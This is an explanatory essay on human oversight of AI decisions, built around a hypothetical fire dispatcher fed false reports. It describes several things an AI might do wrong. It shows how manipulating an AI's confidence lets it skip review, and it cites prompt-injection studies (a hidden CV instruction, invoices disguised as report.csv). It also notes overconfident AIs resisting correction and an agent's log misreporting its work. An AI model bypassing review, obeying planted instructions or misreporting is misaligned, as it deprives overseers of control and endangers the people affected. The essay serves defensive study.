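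The manipulator doesn't have to push the estimate that far. If the supervisor errs 10% of the time, the dispatcher asks only when its estimate is between about 0.18 and 0.95. Above that range it sends the crew in without asking, and below it the crew stays outside, also without review, so someone who wants the residents to die can push the estimate down instead. The exact limits depend on how bad each kind of error is, but whatever they are, a manipulator can bypass the supervisor by pushing the estimate above the upper limit or below the lower one.

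Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that the result depends on a system with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are reasonably good evidence, and that it weakens if either is missing. The paper also cites Ryan Carey's finding that a system with wrong initial assumptions about the human's rationality or values can keep resisting correction, even within the framework meant to prevent this.

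Programming the dispatcher to doubt itself more is a flawed repair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt makes it less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, and a dispatcher with dozens of crews has many. A manipulator who knows about the added doubt can also try to overcome it with more false reports.

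The rule for when an AI system asks a person for approval therefore must not depend only on an estimate that a manipulator can change. A fire service, for example, could require approval for every order to enter a burning building, however confident the dispatcher is. Or it could require approval whenever the reports that decide the order come from people it can't identify.

Some theorists also look for reasons to defer that don't depend on the system's doubts about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in a simplified version of the game, a small set of specified goals can guarantee *corrigibility*, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as limited and studies when to use it. These approaches could keep the off switch working, but the supervisor would still need to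 know when to press it.

### What the person needs to know

In the original game the human knows U, but a fire supervisor doesn't know whether the floor will hold, and she may be reading the same reports as the dispatcher. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation, where the human and the AI each see only part of the facts.

They proved that the pair can do as well as possible with the AI always deferring if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, and with the AI never deferring if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's. So a supervisor who sees only what is on the dispatcher's screen adds nothing in this model, even without a manipulator.

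With a manipulator, deferring to her can make things worse. Suppose she still approves 90% of the good orders, but the false reports lead her to approve every bad one. Deferring to her is then worth 5.4 − 8 = −2.6, slightly less than letting the dispatcher act alone. She becomes useful again if she can get information the manipulator didn't supply, for instance by radioing a crew already on the street or calling a resident on a number from the building's records.

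Between the two extremes, the best arrangement can be surprising. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant has code for deleting files that works properly on only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. Only the human knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5, while running old code on the new system fails harmlessly, for a payoff of −1. When the code matches the system, the payoff is 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

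If the assistant always asks, a human with the old system has to refuse every time because she can't rule out a crash. She therefore blocks some code that would have worked, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Here the assistant does better by asking only when a mistake would be serious and the human has the missing fact.

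Giving the human more information never worsens the best achievable result, but it can lead an optimal AI to defer less often. The number of escalations is therefore a poor measure of how well oversight works. These results assume a rational human, a single decision and feedback that has no downside. In a fire, feedback takes time, so the theory is more useful for working out what the supervisor must know than how often the dispatcher should ask her.

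### Responsibility and the right to object

Under the arguments so far, the judge could be a second program if it had independent information and a low error rate, but the moral arguments apply specifically to people.

If software sends a crew to its death and nobody understood or accepted the risk, there may be nobody the families can fairly hold responsible. Writers on autonomous weapons call this a *responsibility gap*, and many of them want weapons to remain under *meaningful human control*. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for such control, and proposes two necessary conditions.

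Their *tracking* condition says that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if the facts did. They describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had only learned to look for snow in the background, and it failed when someone showed it a husky in the snow. A dispatcher that concludes a building is empty because three callers say so has a similar flaw. It tracks what callers say, which usually matches where people are, but a manipulator can supply false reports.

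Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and can also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver who was unable to drive well at the moment of a crash is responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

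Tracing requires the same person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility. Suppose the dispatcher's programmers know that it counts three calls from one phone as three reports, but they assume the fire service checks for repeat calls. The fire chief accepts responsibility for every assignment but assumes the software does the checking. Neither the programmers nor the chief meets both conditions, so the dispatcher is outside meaningful human control even if a supervisor watches it all night.

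On this account, control doesn't always require a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a highly autonomous system could satisfy both conditions if people constrained its use properly. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept remains vague and contested in law, where the formal duties have developed separately. Some critics, including the Holy See, go further than either condition and hold that a machine should never control a person's life or death, however advanced it is. Their view would rule out the dispatcher acting alone even if it saved more lives than people do.

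A person affected by a decision should also be able to challenge it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) relates this to due process, noting that people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice and no real chance to inspect or contest them. He adds that fixed rules can't adapt to unusual circumstances, though he doubts that a general right to a human decision is wise.

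The right to contest a decision is more useful when there is time to exercise it. A patient who has dropped down a transplant list may have weeks to ask why. A firefighter at the door can radio that the floor is giving way, but the warning helps only if it reaches a person with the authority to change the order. The resident upstairs can't object at all, and may not even know that a decision has gone against her. Other people can investigate the decision afterwards, but their findings can protect only future residents.

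### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

Green is also a sharp critic of human oversight. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 pieces of proposed or enacted legislation, and concluded that most evidence contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. He argues that a promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to buy and lets its owners blame the reviewer when it fails.

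Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because the score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it can't improve them. He concludes that a court unwilling to allow COMPAS without oversight had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

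A fire service could make the same mistake by adopting a dispatcher that any caller can fool, on the grounds that a supervisor will approve every order. But a system that is unfit to act alone can still be worth using under supervision. In the example above, acting alone is worth −2, while deferring to a supervisor with a 10% error rate is worth 4.6. The supervisor therefore makes the system useful, provided that the 10% comes from a realistic test that includes manipulated cases. Green complains that policymakers rarely ask for such a test, and he seems right about this.

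His own remedy keeps people involved. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and get public approval. He suggests modelling the approval on local surveillance ordinances. Seattle's fire department adopted the Corti software without this approval. A dispatcher who reviews each prompt can't make up for that, because she has no say in whether the city should use the software.

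### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters that clogged at the start of the accident. Less than two weeks later, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

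Something similar happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software had failed to recognise her as a person and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. But within days of the crash, the local police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charging the safety driver.

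This is worse when the system has been manipulated, because the supervisor's approval is on record and the manipulator may never be found. After a crew dies in an empty building, the log shows that the supervisor had 20 seconds and pressed "approve," but not who decided that unverified calls could count as confirmation.

Elish credits automation with making flying much safer, but she doesn't conclude that people should be taken out of the loop. She also describes a case where the blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Misplaced blame is therefore avoidable, and it helps if investigators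 examine the design before anyone assigns blame.

The tracing condition also helps here if organisations apply it before an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that it is meant to ensure that people are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame. In practice, a named official would have to accept responsibility for the sources the dispatcher trusts, and the supervisor would answer only for what she could see and change. Training helps too. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that airlines teach pilots how their automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand sometimes to stay in practice. But the column warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of control.

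### Decisions too fast to review

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro challenges the idea that higher stakes call for more human review. He argues, without presenting data, that a last-minute override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm, because people in a crisis are under stress and have little time and poor information.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. Defenders of human judgment say that only a person on the spot can read the context, such as how the van moves and whether that is normal for the area. Santoro replies that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model, and if they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress. He answers the objection that every battle is new by asking why one exhausted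 operator would handle novelty better than a model trained on extensive data.

He also argues that an individual soldier shouldn't decide how to balance the risk of overlooking a real threat against the risk of killing civilians. Commanders and lawmakers should set that balance beforehand, and the system should apply it consistently. People would still monitor the system for signs of general failure, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks.

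Much of this is persuasive for accidental errors but weaker against a manipulator, who can study the system's built-in rules and supply the cues that satisfy them. A manipulator who needs only one bad decision may cause no drift for a monitor to notice. Santoro's claim also concerns an operator with no more information than the system has. Garber and colleagues' result supports him in that case, but implies that an operator with separate information can be worth asking. And some life-threatening assignments leave time for a check. A transplant team, for example, can compare a dialysis entry with the original file.

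When a decision really must be made in seconds, people have to exercise control beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision-avoidance systems in aircraft, which pilots normally defer to in an emergency. A pilot may override the system in special cases, such as when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously ignoring theirs. She also has a duty to check before take-off, or have others check, that the system will let her do what she ought to do. Military commanders have a similar duty before deploying an autonomous weapon, and that duty includes considering whether the enemy could tamper with it.

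The fire service's equivalent is to decide in advance, with the people who may have to live with the result, what the dispatcher will do at night if a report is suspect and nobody has time to check it. Santoro's argument supports deciding in advance, because people then have time to use their judgment.

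## Do human reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Reviewers catch some wrong decisions, but in experiments they let many through, and people working with a compromised AI agent usually don't notice anything wrong. In the earlier example of the burning building, the value of asking the supervisor depended on how often she approved good orders and how often she approved bad ones. Most of the experiments below involved doctors and none involved fire crews, so they are better evidence about what helps or hinders a reviewer than about how many bad orders a fire supervisor would stop.

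### A diagnostic AI that gradually fails

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors) to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand to make it less reliable over the experiment. Participants heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%.

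In the first block, participants classified 81.45% of the recordings correctly, fewer than if they had accepted every AI recommendation. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58.33%. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its errors, but they were less accurate than participants who had not yet seen the AI's answer. Accuracy without advice stayed about the same in all four blocks, which suggests that the advice caused the drop.

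Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. In the last block, this group was right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected classifying first to protect participants. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in that block, so every switch to the AI's answer turned a correct classification into a wrong one.

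By the third block, these participants had become less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgment before they questioned the AI. A fire supervisor who has heard that the dispatcher outperforms her might also question her own judgment first.

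After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. A doctor who overrides one bad recommendation without suspecting a wider fault has no reason to report it, so Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to also monitor the system's output for unusual shifts.

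The experiment took place in a lab, where participants had only a recording, a picture of the sound and a few facts about the patient. A real clinician would know more but have less time. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so those results have two possible causes. Few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower or partial failure might be even harder to notice.

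### Wrong advice on scans and in consultations

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with recommendations from a simulated AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports how accurate they were when the recommendation was correct and when it was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had raised a false alarm about it, and how often they did so without the AI.

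| Readers' experience | Breast scans: accuracy with correct advice | Breast scans: accuracy with wrong advice | Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans: rated unremarkable with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in the breast-scan and brain-scan experiments, but it did not reliably protect against wrong advice. The most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the breast scans wrong when the advice was wrong. The brain-scan results look better for experts, but each group contributed only 30 readings with the AI and 30 without it. In the heart-sound experiment, experience made no difference.

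In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in ChatGPT's suggestions affect doctors' diagnoses. Their protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Mean diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. These averages cover all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three cases where neither saw errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points.

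However, both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The mammography figures have the same limitation. To measure the harm from wrong advice, we also need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake on their own.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses when AI suggestions were visible and when they were hidden. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140. When the leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Doctors could not have copied suggestions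 they didn't see, so copying probably doesn't account for all the matches in the visible group either.

After statistical adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate by 17 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. The result also shows a problem with how some studies count automation bias. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, which can include mistakes the trainee would have made anyway.

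A reviewer who would have made the same mistake as the machine can't catch it, however sceptical she is. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases do, and that efforts aimed only at reducing bias have had inconsistent results. For example, telling a fire supervisor to be more critical won't help her if she doesn't know that a certain type of roof collapses early.

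### When a person and an AI do better together

The tool in the Spanish study improved diagnosis overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations in which at least one was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the AI. Most of the benefit came from difficult cases, with accuracy rising by about 44 points in the hardest quarter and falling by about 8 in the easiest. The researchers treat this breakdown as exploratory, and the paper lists the company that makes the tool as an affiliation, so an independent team should repeat the study.

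Breast screening provides stronger evidence. Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, included about 106,000 women. Radiologists read some women's scans with AI support and the others by standard double reading. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44% without making false alarms more likely.

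By contrast, in a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors had good advice available but gained little from it. A fire supervisor could make the same kind of mistake by overruling an AI dispatcher's correct assessment that people are upstairs.

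Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a team can fail it and still beat the person alone. Teams did better than either partner when the person was the more accurate of the two, and they tended to do better at creating content than at making decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites the meta-analysis as a warning about poorly designed oversight.

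That may not help a supervisor whose dispatcher has been fooled, even if she is then the more accurate of the two. The participants in the heart-sound experiment were more accurate than the AI from the second block on, and its advice still made them worse, possibly because the system had worked at first and most of them never realised that it had stopped working. A supervisor can use her greater accuracy only if she knows about it, and a manipulator will try to keep her from finding out.

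### Errors that someone wants the reviewer to miss

In most of these studies, the researchers planted wrong advice but left the evidence alone. The brain scan still showed a healthy artery, so a reader could see that the AI was wrong by looking closely enough. The experiments are therefore quite good models of accidental errors and of attacks that change only the system's output. If a manipulator also falsifies the evidence, or picks the errors that look most convincing, the reviewer has much less evidence that the AI is wrong.

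*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it tested people against deliberate deception. The researchers gave 303 participants ordinary tasks to do with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or writing a medical report. They had compromised each agent. In the hiring task, a hidden instruction in a CV changed the ranking of candidates, and in the medical task, a tampered questionnaire skewed the diagnosis. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

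Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% said they had noticed something odd or were unsure. The figure was 20% for those who saw a reminder beside every answer, and 25% for those who got an alert that interrupted their work whenever the agent produced something suspicious. Even with these timely alerts, three quarters reported nothing odd. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes. If its results table is right, only 60 people saw each of the stronger warnings, and the difference between 20% and 25% is three people.

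Technical experts did no better than other participants. With the general warning, 6.8% of experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others, a gap too small to show that experts did worse. Li and colleagues think experts examined the quality of the agent's work and assumed the process behind it was sound. Participants rated the medical task the most dangerous of the nine but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it, so knowing that a task is dangerous evidently wasn't enough to make them check.

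These participants were trying to finish a task and did not know the study was about security, so a supervisor whose job is to look for bad assignments would probably notice more. But participants were asked only whether something seemed unusual. Just 2.7% correctly identified the attack, and a supervisor who feels vaguely uneasy may still approve the order.

### What the approval screen shows

Many AI agents ask a person to approve an action before they take it, but the person often sees only a short description, which can hide the details that make the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor summary totals but not the underlying invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the invoices into a file called "report.csv" and then ask for permission to send that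 file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful. Participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests when the screen showed only a short description of the action, and 24.2% when it stated the combined effect of the action and linked it to a record the agent couldn't edit. With the more detailed screen, they also approved slightly fewer harmless requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%) and took about twice as long (33 seconds instead of 16).

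Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. A plain log with the same facts in time order reduced harmful approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the stated effect could be due to chance. The study was exploratory and assumed that the stated effects were correct. In a separate test, the software that generates them detected 89.2% of violations, so a real screen would sometimes show nothing wrong when there was a violation.

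Suppose the supervisor in the burning building example approved good and bad orders as often as the volunteers approved harmless and harmful requests. Asking her would then be worth about 1.1 with the short description and 3.2 with the stated effect, compared with 6 for a perfect judge and 0 for keeping every crew outside. The exact values mean little because the volunteers reviewed file transfers, not fires, but a better screen could make the same people nearly three times as useful.

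In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own account and 98% when they read a description generated from the action itself. With the generated description, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. No people took part, so these percentages don't measure how often a human supervisor would be fooled.

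More information about the agent's work does not always help. In the first of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants, one agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. In the last study, participants saw a redesigned summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

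Showing the supervisor the message "Crew 7 is the best match for this chemical fire" encourages her to agree with the AI dispatcher. It would be more useful to tell her that the match depends on a training record someone edited that morning. That information must come from the record system's own log, because a deceived or compromised dispatcher can't be relied on to report the edit.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

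Of these remedies, giving the reviewer information from outside the system has the best support. In the approval study, it more than halved the share of harmful requests that people let through. This fits the earlier result that a supervisor adds nothing if she sees only what the AI sees. Outside information isn't enough, though, because participants in the heart-sound experiment could hear the heart themselves and many still deferred to the AI. A supervisor would also need a rule for when the sources disagree. For example, if a crew on the street reports a light upstairs, she could be required to treat the building as occupied, however many callers say it is empty.

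Asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer failed to protect their independence in the experiment that tested it directly. Schlicker and colleagues think it may still preserve diagnostic skill, and that it could work better for other tasks or with proper training. One untested variation would make the first judgment binding unless the reviewer can name a piece of evidence, other than the AI's disagreement, that changed her mind.

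The evidence that general AI training helps reviewers catch wrong decisions is weak. The doctors in Qazi's study had received such training and still did worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong. After Li and colleagues' experiment, over 90% of participants who had perceived a risk said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers did not test whether they were. Rehearsing the specific attacks a service is likely to face might work better than a general course, although these studies don't establish that.

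Qazi's group also ran a trial of *nudges*, small changes in how information is presented that are meant to influence a decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The nudge showed the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, according to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences. Such signals could draw doctors' attention to accidental errors, which often come with low confidence. They are a poor defence against manipulation, because a manipulator who makes the system confident also changes the colour. Displaying a high baseline accuracy could even backfire, if the advertised 96% caused participants to doubt themselves in the heart-sound experiment.

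Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two supervisors each approve 85.8% of good orders and 24.2% of bad ones, as the volunteers did with the best screen, and a crew goes in only if both approve. If their errors are independent, both will approve about 6% of the bad orders and 74% of the good ones. In the burning-building example, this raises the value of asking from 3.2 to about 4. But if both are fooled by the same false reports, the second supervisor only adds delay. She should therefore have a different source of information, and preferably form her view without knowing the first supervisor's decision.

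The MASAI trial compared two ways of finding cancer, with double reading in the comparison group, but it did not test whether a second radiologist catches an AI's mistakes.

A service can also plant test errors among the real decisions, much as the researchers did in these experiments. None of the studies compared reviewers who received such tests with reviewers who didn't, so it is unclear whether the tests keep people alert. They might, because Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main problem when harmful requests are rare. Even if they don't, the tests are worthwhile because they measure how often a supervisor approves bad orders. With 100 planted errors and a measured miss rate of 24%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The service would have to ensure that an approved test order never reaches a crew, and the tests should include cases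 with falsified evidence as well as obvious mistakes.

Reviewers also need to keep the skills that let them recognise a bad decision. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. This is a single study, and something else may have changed between the two periods. But a loss of skill like this would be especially harmful when the AI has failed and the reviewer has to take over.

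In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. They base their argument on earlier research and don't test these measures. The colonoscopy study doesn't show whether practice without AI would restore what the doctors had lost.

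A fire service could test its supervisors' unaided judgment by having them spend a few hours each month assigning crews to past incidents from the original calls and sensor readings, with the AI dispatcher switched off. An instructor could then compare their choices with what later turned out to be true about each incident. If a supervisor's results decline over a year, the service should give her more practice before relying on her to overrule the AI.

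## What is a conservative default, and when is there none?

When the supervisor can't answer in time, the AI dispatcher uses a conservative default. A fire service has at least four to choose from, and each puts different people at risk.

### Four defaults for the dispatcher

The simplest default is to do nothing. The dispatcher sends no crew until a person decides, so the crew is safe and the residents bear the whole risk. A manipulator who wants the residents to die then only has to make the dispatcher unsure, which is usually easier than making it certain of something false.

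Another option is to keep the last plan a person approved. Crews on the road continue to their incidents, and crews inside a building stay there. This works well if the manipulation began after the approval, because none of the false reports influenced the plan. But it endangers crews inside a building if the fire has changed since then, and it doesn't help someone reporting a new fire, because no approved plan covers it.

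The dispatcher could also take the most reversible step that is still useful, such as sending a crew to the street to connect its hoses and wait. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should hold back, gives a reason for this approach. An early irreversible action limits what anyone can correct later, so judging it means counting all the harm that follows from it. A crew on the street can still go in or drive away, but the step is reversible only for the crew. The residents bear the risk of the delay and can't get back the minutes they spend in smoke, and people elsewhere in the city have one crew fewer.

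Finally, the service can use a fixed rule that ignores the AI. For example, the two nearest crews might go to any reported apartment fire, and the officer at the door would decide whether to enter. Because the rule ignores training and fatigue, it may send a crew that isn't equipped for the fire, which endangers the crew and the residents. But if the rule uses only the address and the positions of the trucks, the manipulator gains nothing by editing a training record or adding "List the building as empty" to a report. He can still report a fire that doesn't exist, and the German liver scandal showed that false inputs can defeat a fixed rule.

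For a new fire, the best of these is probably a fixed rule that sends the crew as far as the street. Help arrives even if the AI has been fooled, and an officer who can see the building decides whether to enter.

### A car that stops by itself

Automated driving has the most developed default of this kind, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable state, usually a stop, that the vehicle reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip.

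A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that systems that need a person who can take over must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

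The new rules call this a *mitigated* risk condition. An amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. "Mitigated" seems the better word, because stopping lowers the risk but doesn't always minimise it. In San Francisco, for instance, stopped driverless cars have got in the way of fire crews.

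The fire service can copy both the order of events and the burden of proof. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must monitor it on the road. A fire service needs to rehearse its default as well as test its dispatcher, because it will rely on the default when the dispatcher fails.

Stopping is a safer default for a car than for the dispatcher. A car is dangerous mainly because it moves, so braking removes most of the danger, but stopping the dispatcher doesn't stop a fire.

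### Planning for the worst plausible case

Some researchers define caution mathematically instead of choosing one safe action in advance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many *world-models*, which are possible accounts of how the world responds to its actions. The agent updates these probabilities as it observes more.

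The agent takes the most probable models in order until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under the least favourable of those models, and follows the plan with the best score:

best plan = argmax over π of [ min over ν in *M*(β) of *V*(π, ν) ]

Here *M*(β) is the set of models the agent has kept, and *V*(π, ν) is the expected future reward of plan π if model ν is true.

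Suppose the dispatcher gives a probability of 0.90 to a sound floor with people to rescue, 0.08 to a floor that will collapse, and 0.02 to everything else. With β at 0.95, the dispatcher keeps the sound floor and the collapse. In the units of the earlier example, sending the crew in scores −20 at worst and keeping it outside scores 0, so the crew stays outside. Weighting the same two possibilities by their probabilities would give 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × (−20) = 7.4, and the crew would go in.

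The agent can also defer to a *mentor*, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result beats its own worst-case score by more than a random margin. It also defers if even its best plan has a worst-case score of 0, on the paper's reward scale of 0 to 1.

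Cohen and Hutter prove a result about events that have never happened before. For such an event *E*, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability the agent initially gave to the true world-model and *c* is a constant that depends on *E*. The proof uses a second model that matches the true world until *E* happens and pays no reward afterwards. As long as *E* hasn't happened, the agent's observations fit both models equally well. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model in its set, and any plan that would immediately cause *E* scores 0.

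The product *c* × *w* is the initial probability of that second model. If that probability is one in a million, the formula guarantees a risk below 1% only when β is above 0.99999999. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and nobody could run the exact calculation with a realistically large set of them. But the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking it less and less often.

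The theorem still holds when reports are false, because one of the models can be a world with a manipulator. But false reports make the guarantee much less useful, because the theorem defines events by the agent's record of actions and observations. If false reports make a collapsing building look exactly like a sound one, the two count as the same event. A rule against unprecedented events also doesn't prevent the agent from sending a crew into a burning building, because doing so is routine.

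A manipulator can also remove the pessimism at practical settings of β. If his reports raise the probability that the floor is sound from 0.90 to 0.97, that model alone exceeds the 0.95 threshold. The dispatcher then stops considering a collapse and sends the crew in.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a huge loss possible. Once it regularly receives high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent won't cause certain events that have simple descriptions before a mentor has caused them. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action but must know a safe one, which may not exist in a situation such as a fire.

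### Penalising lasting changes

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, reduce an action's score if it changes what the agent could later achieve. The designer gives the agent a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after each action:

penalty(*a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

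score(*a*) = reward(*a*) − λ × penalty(*a*) / scale

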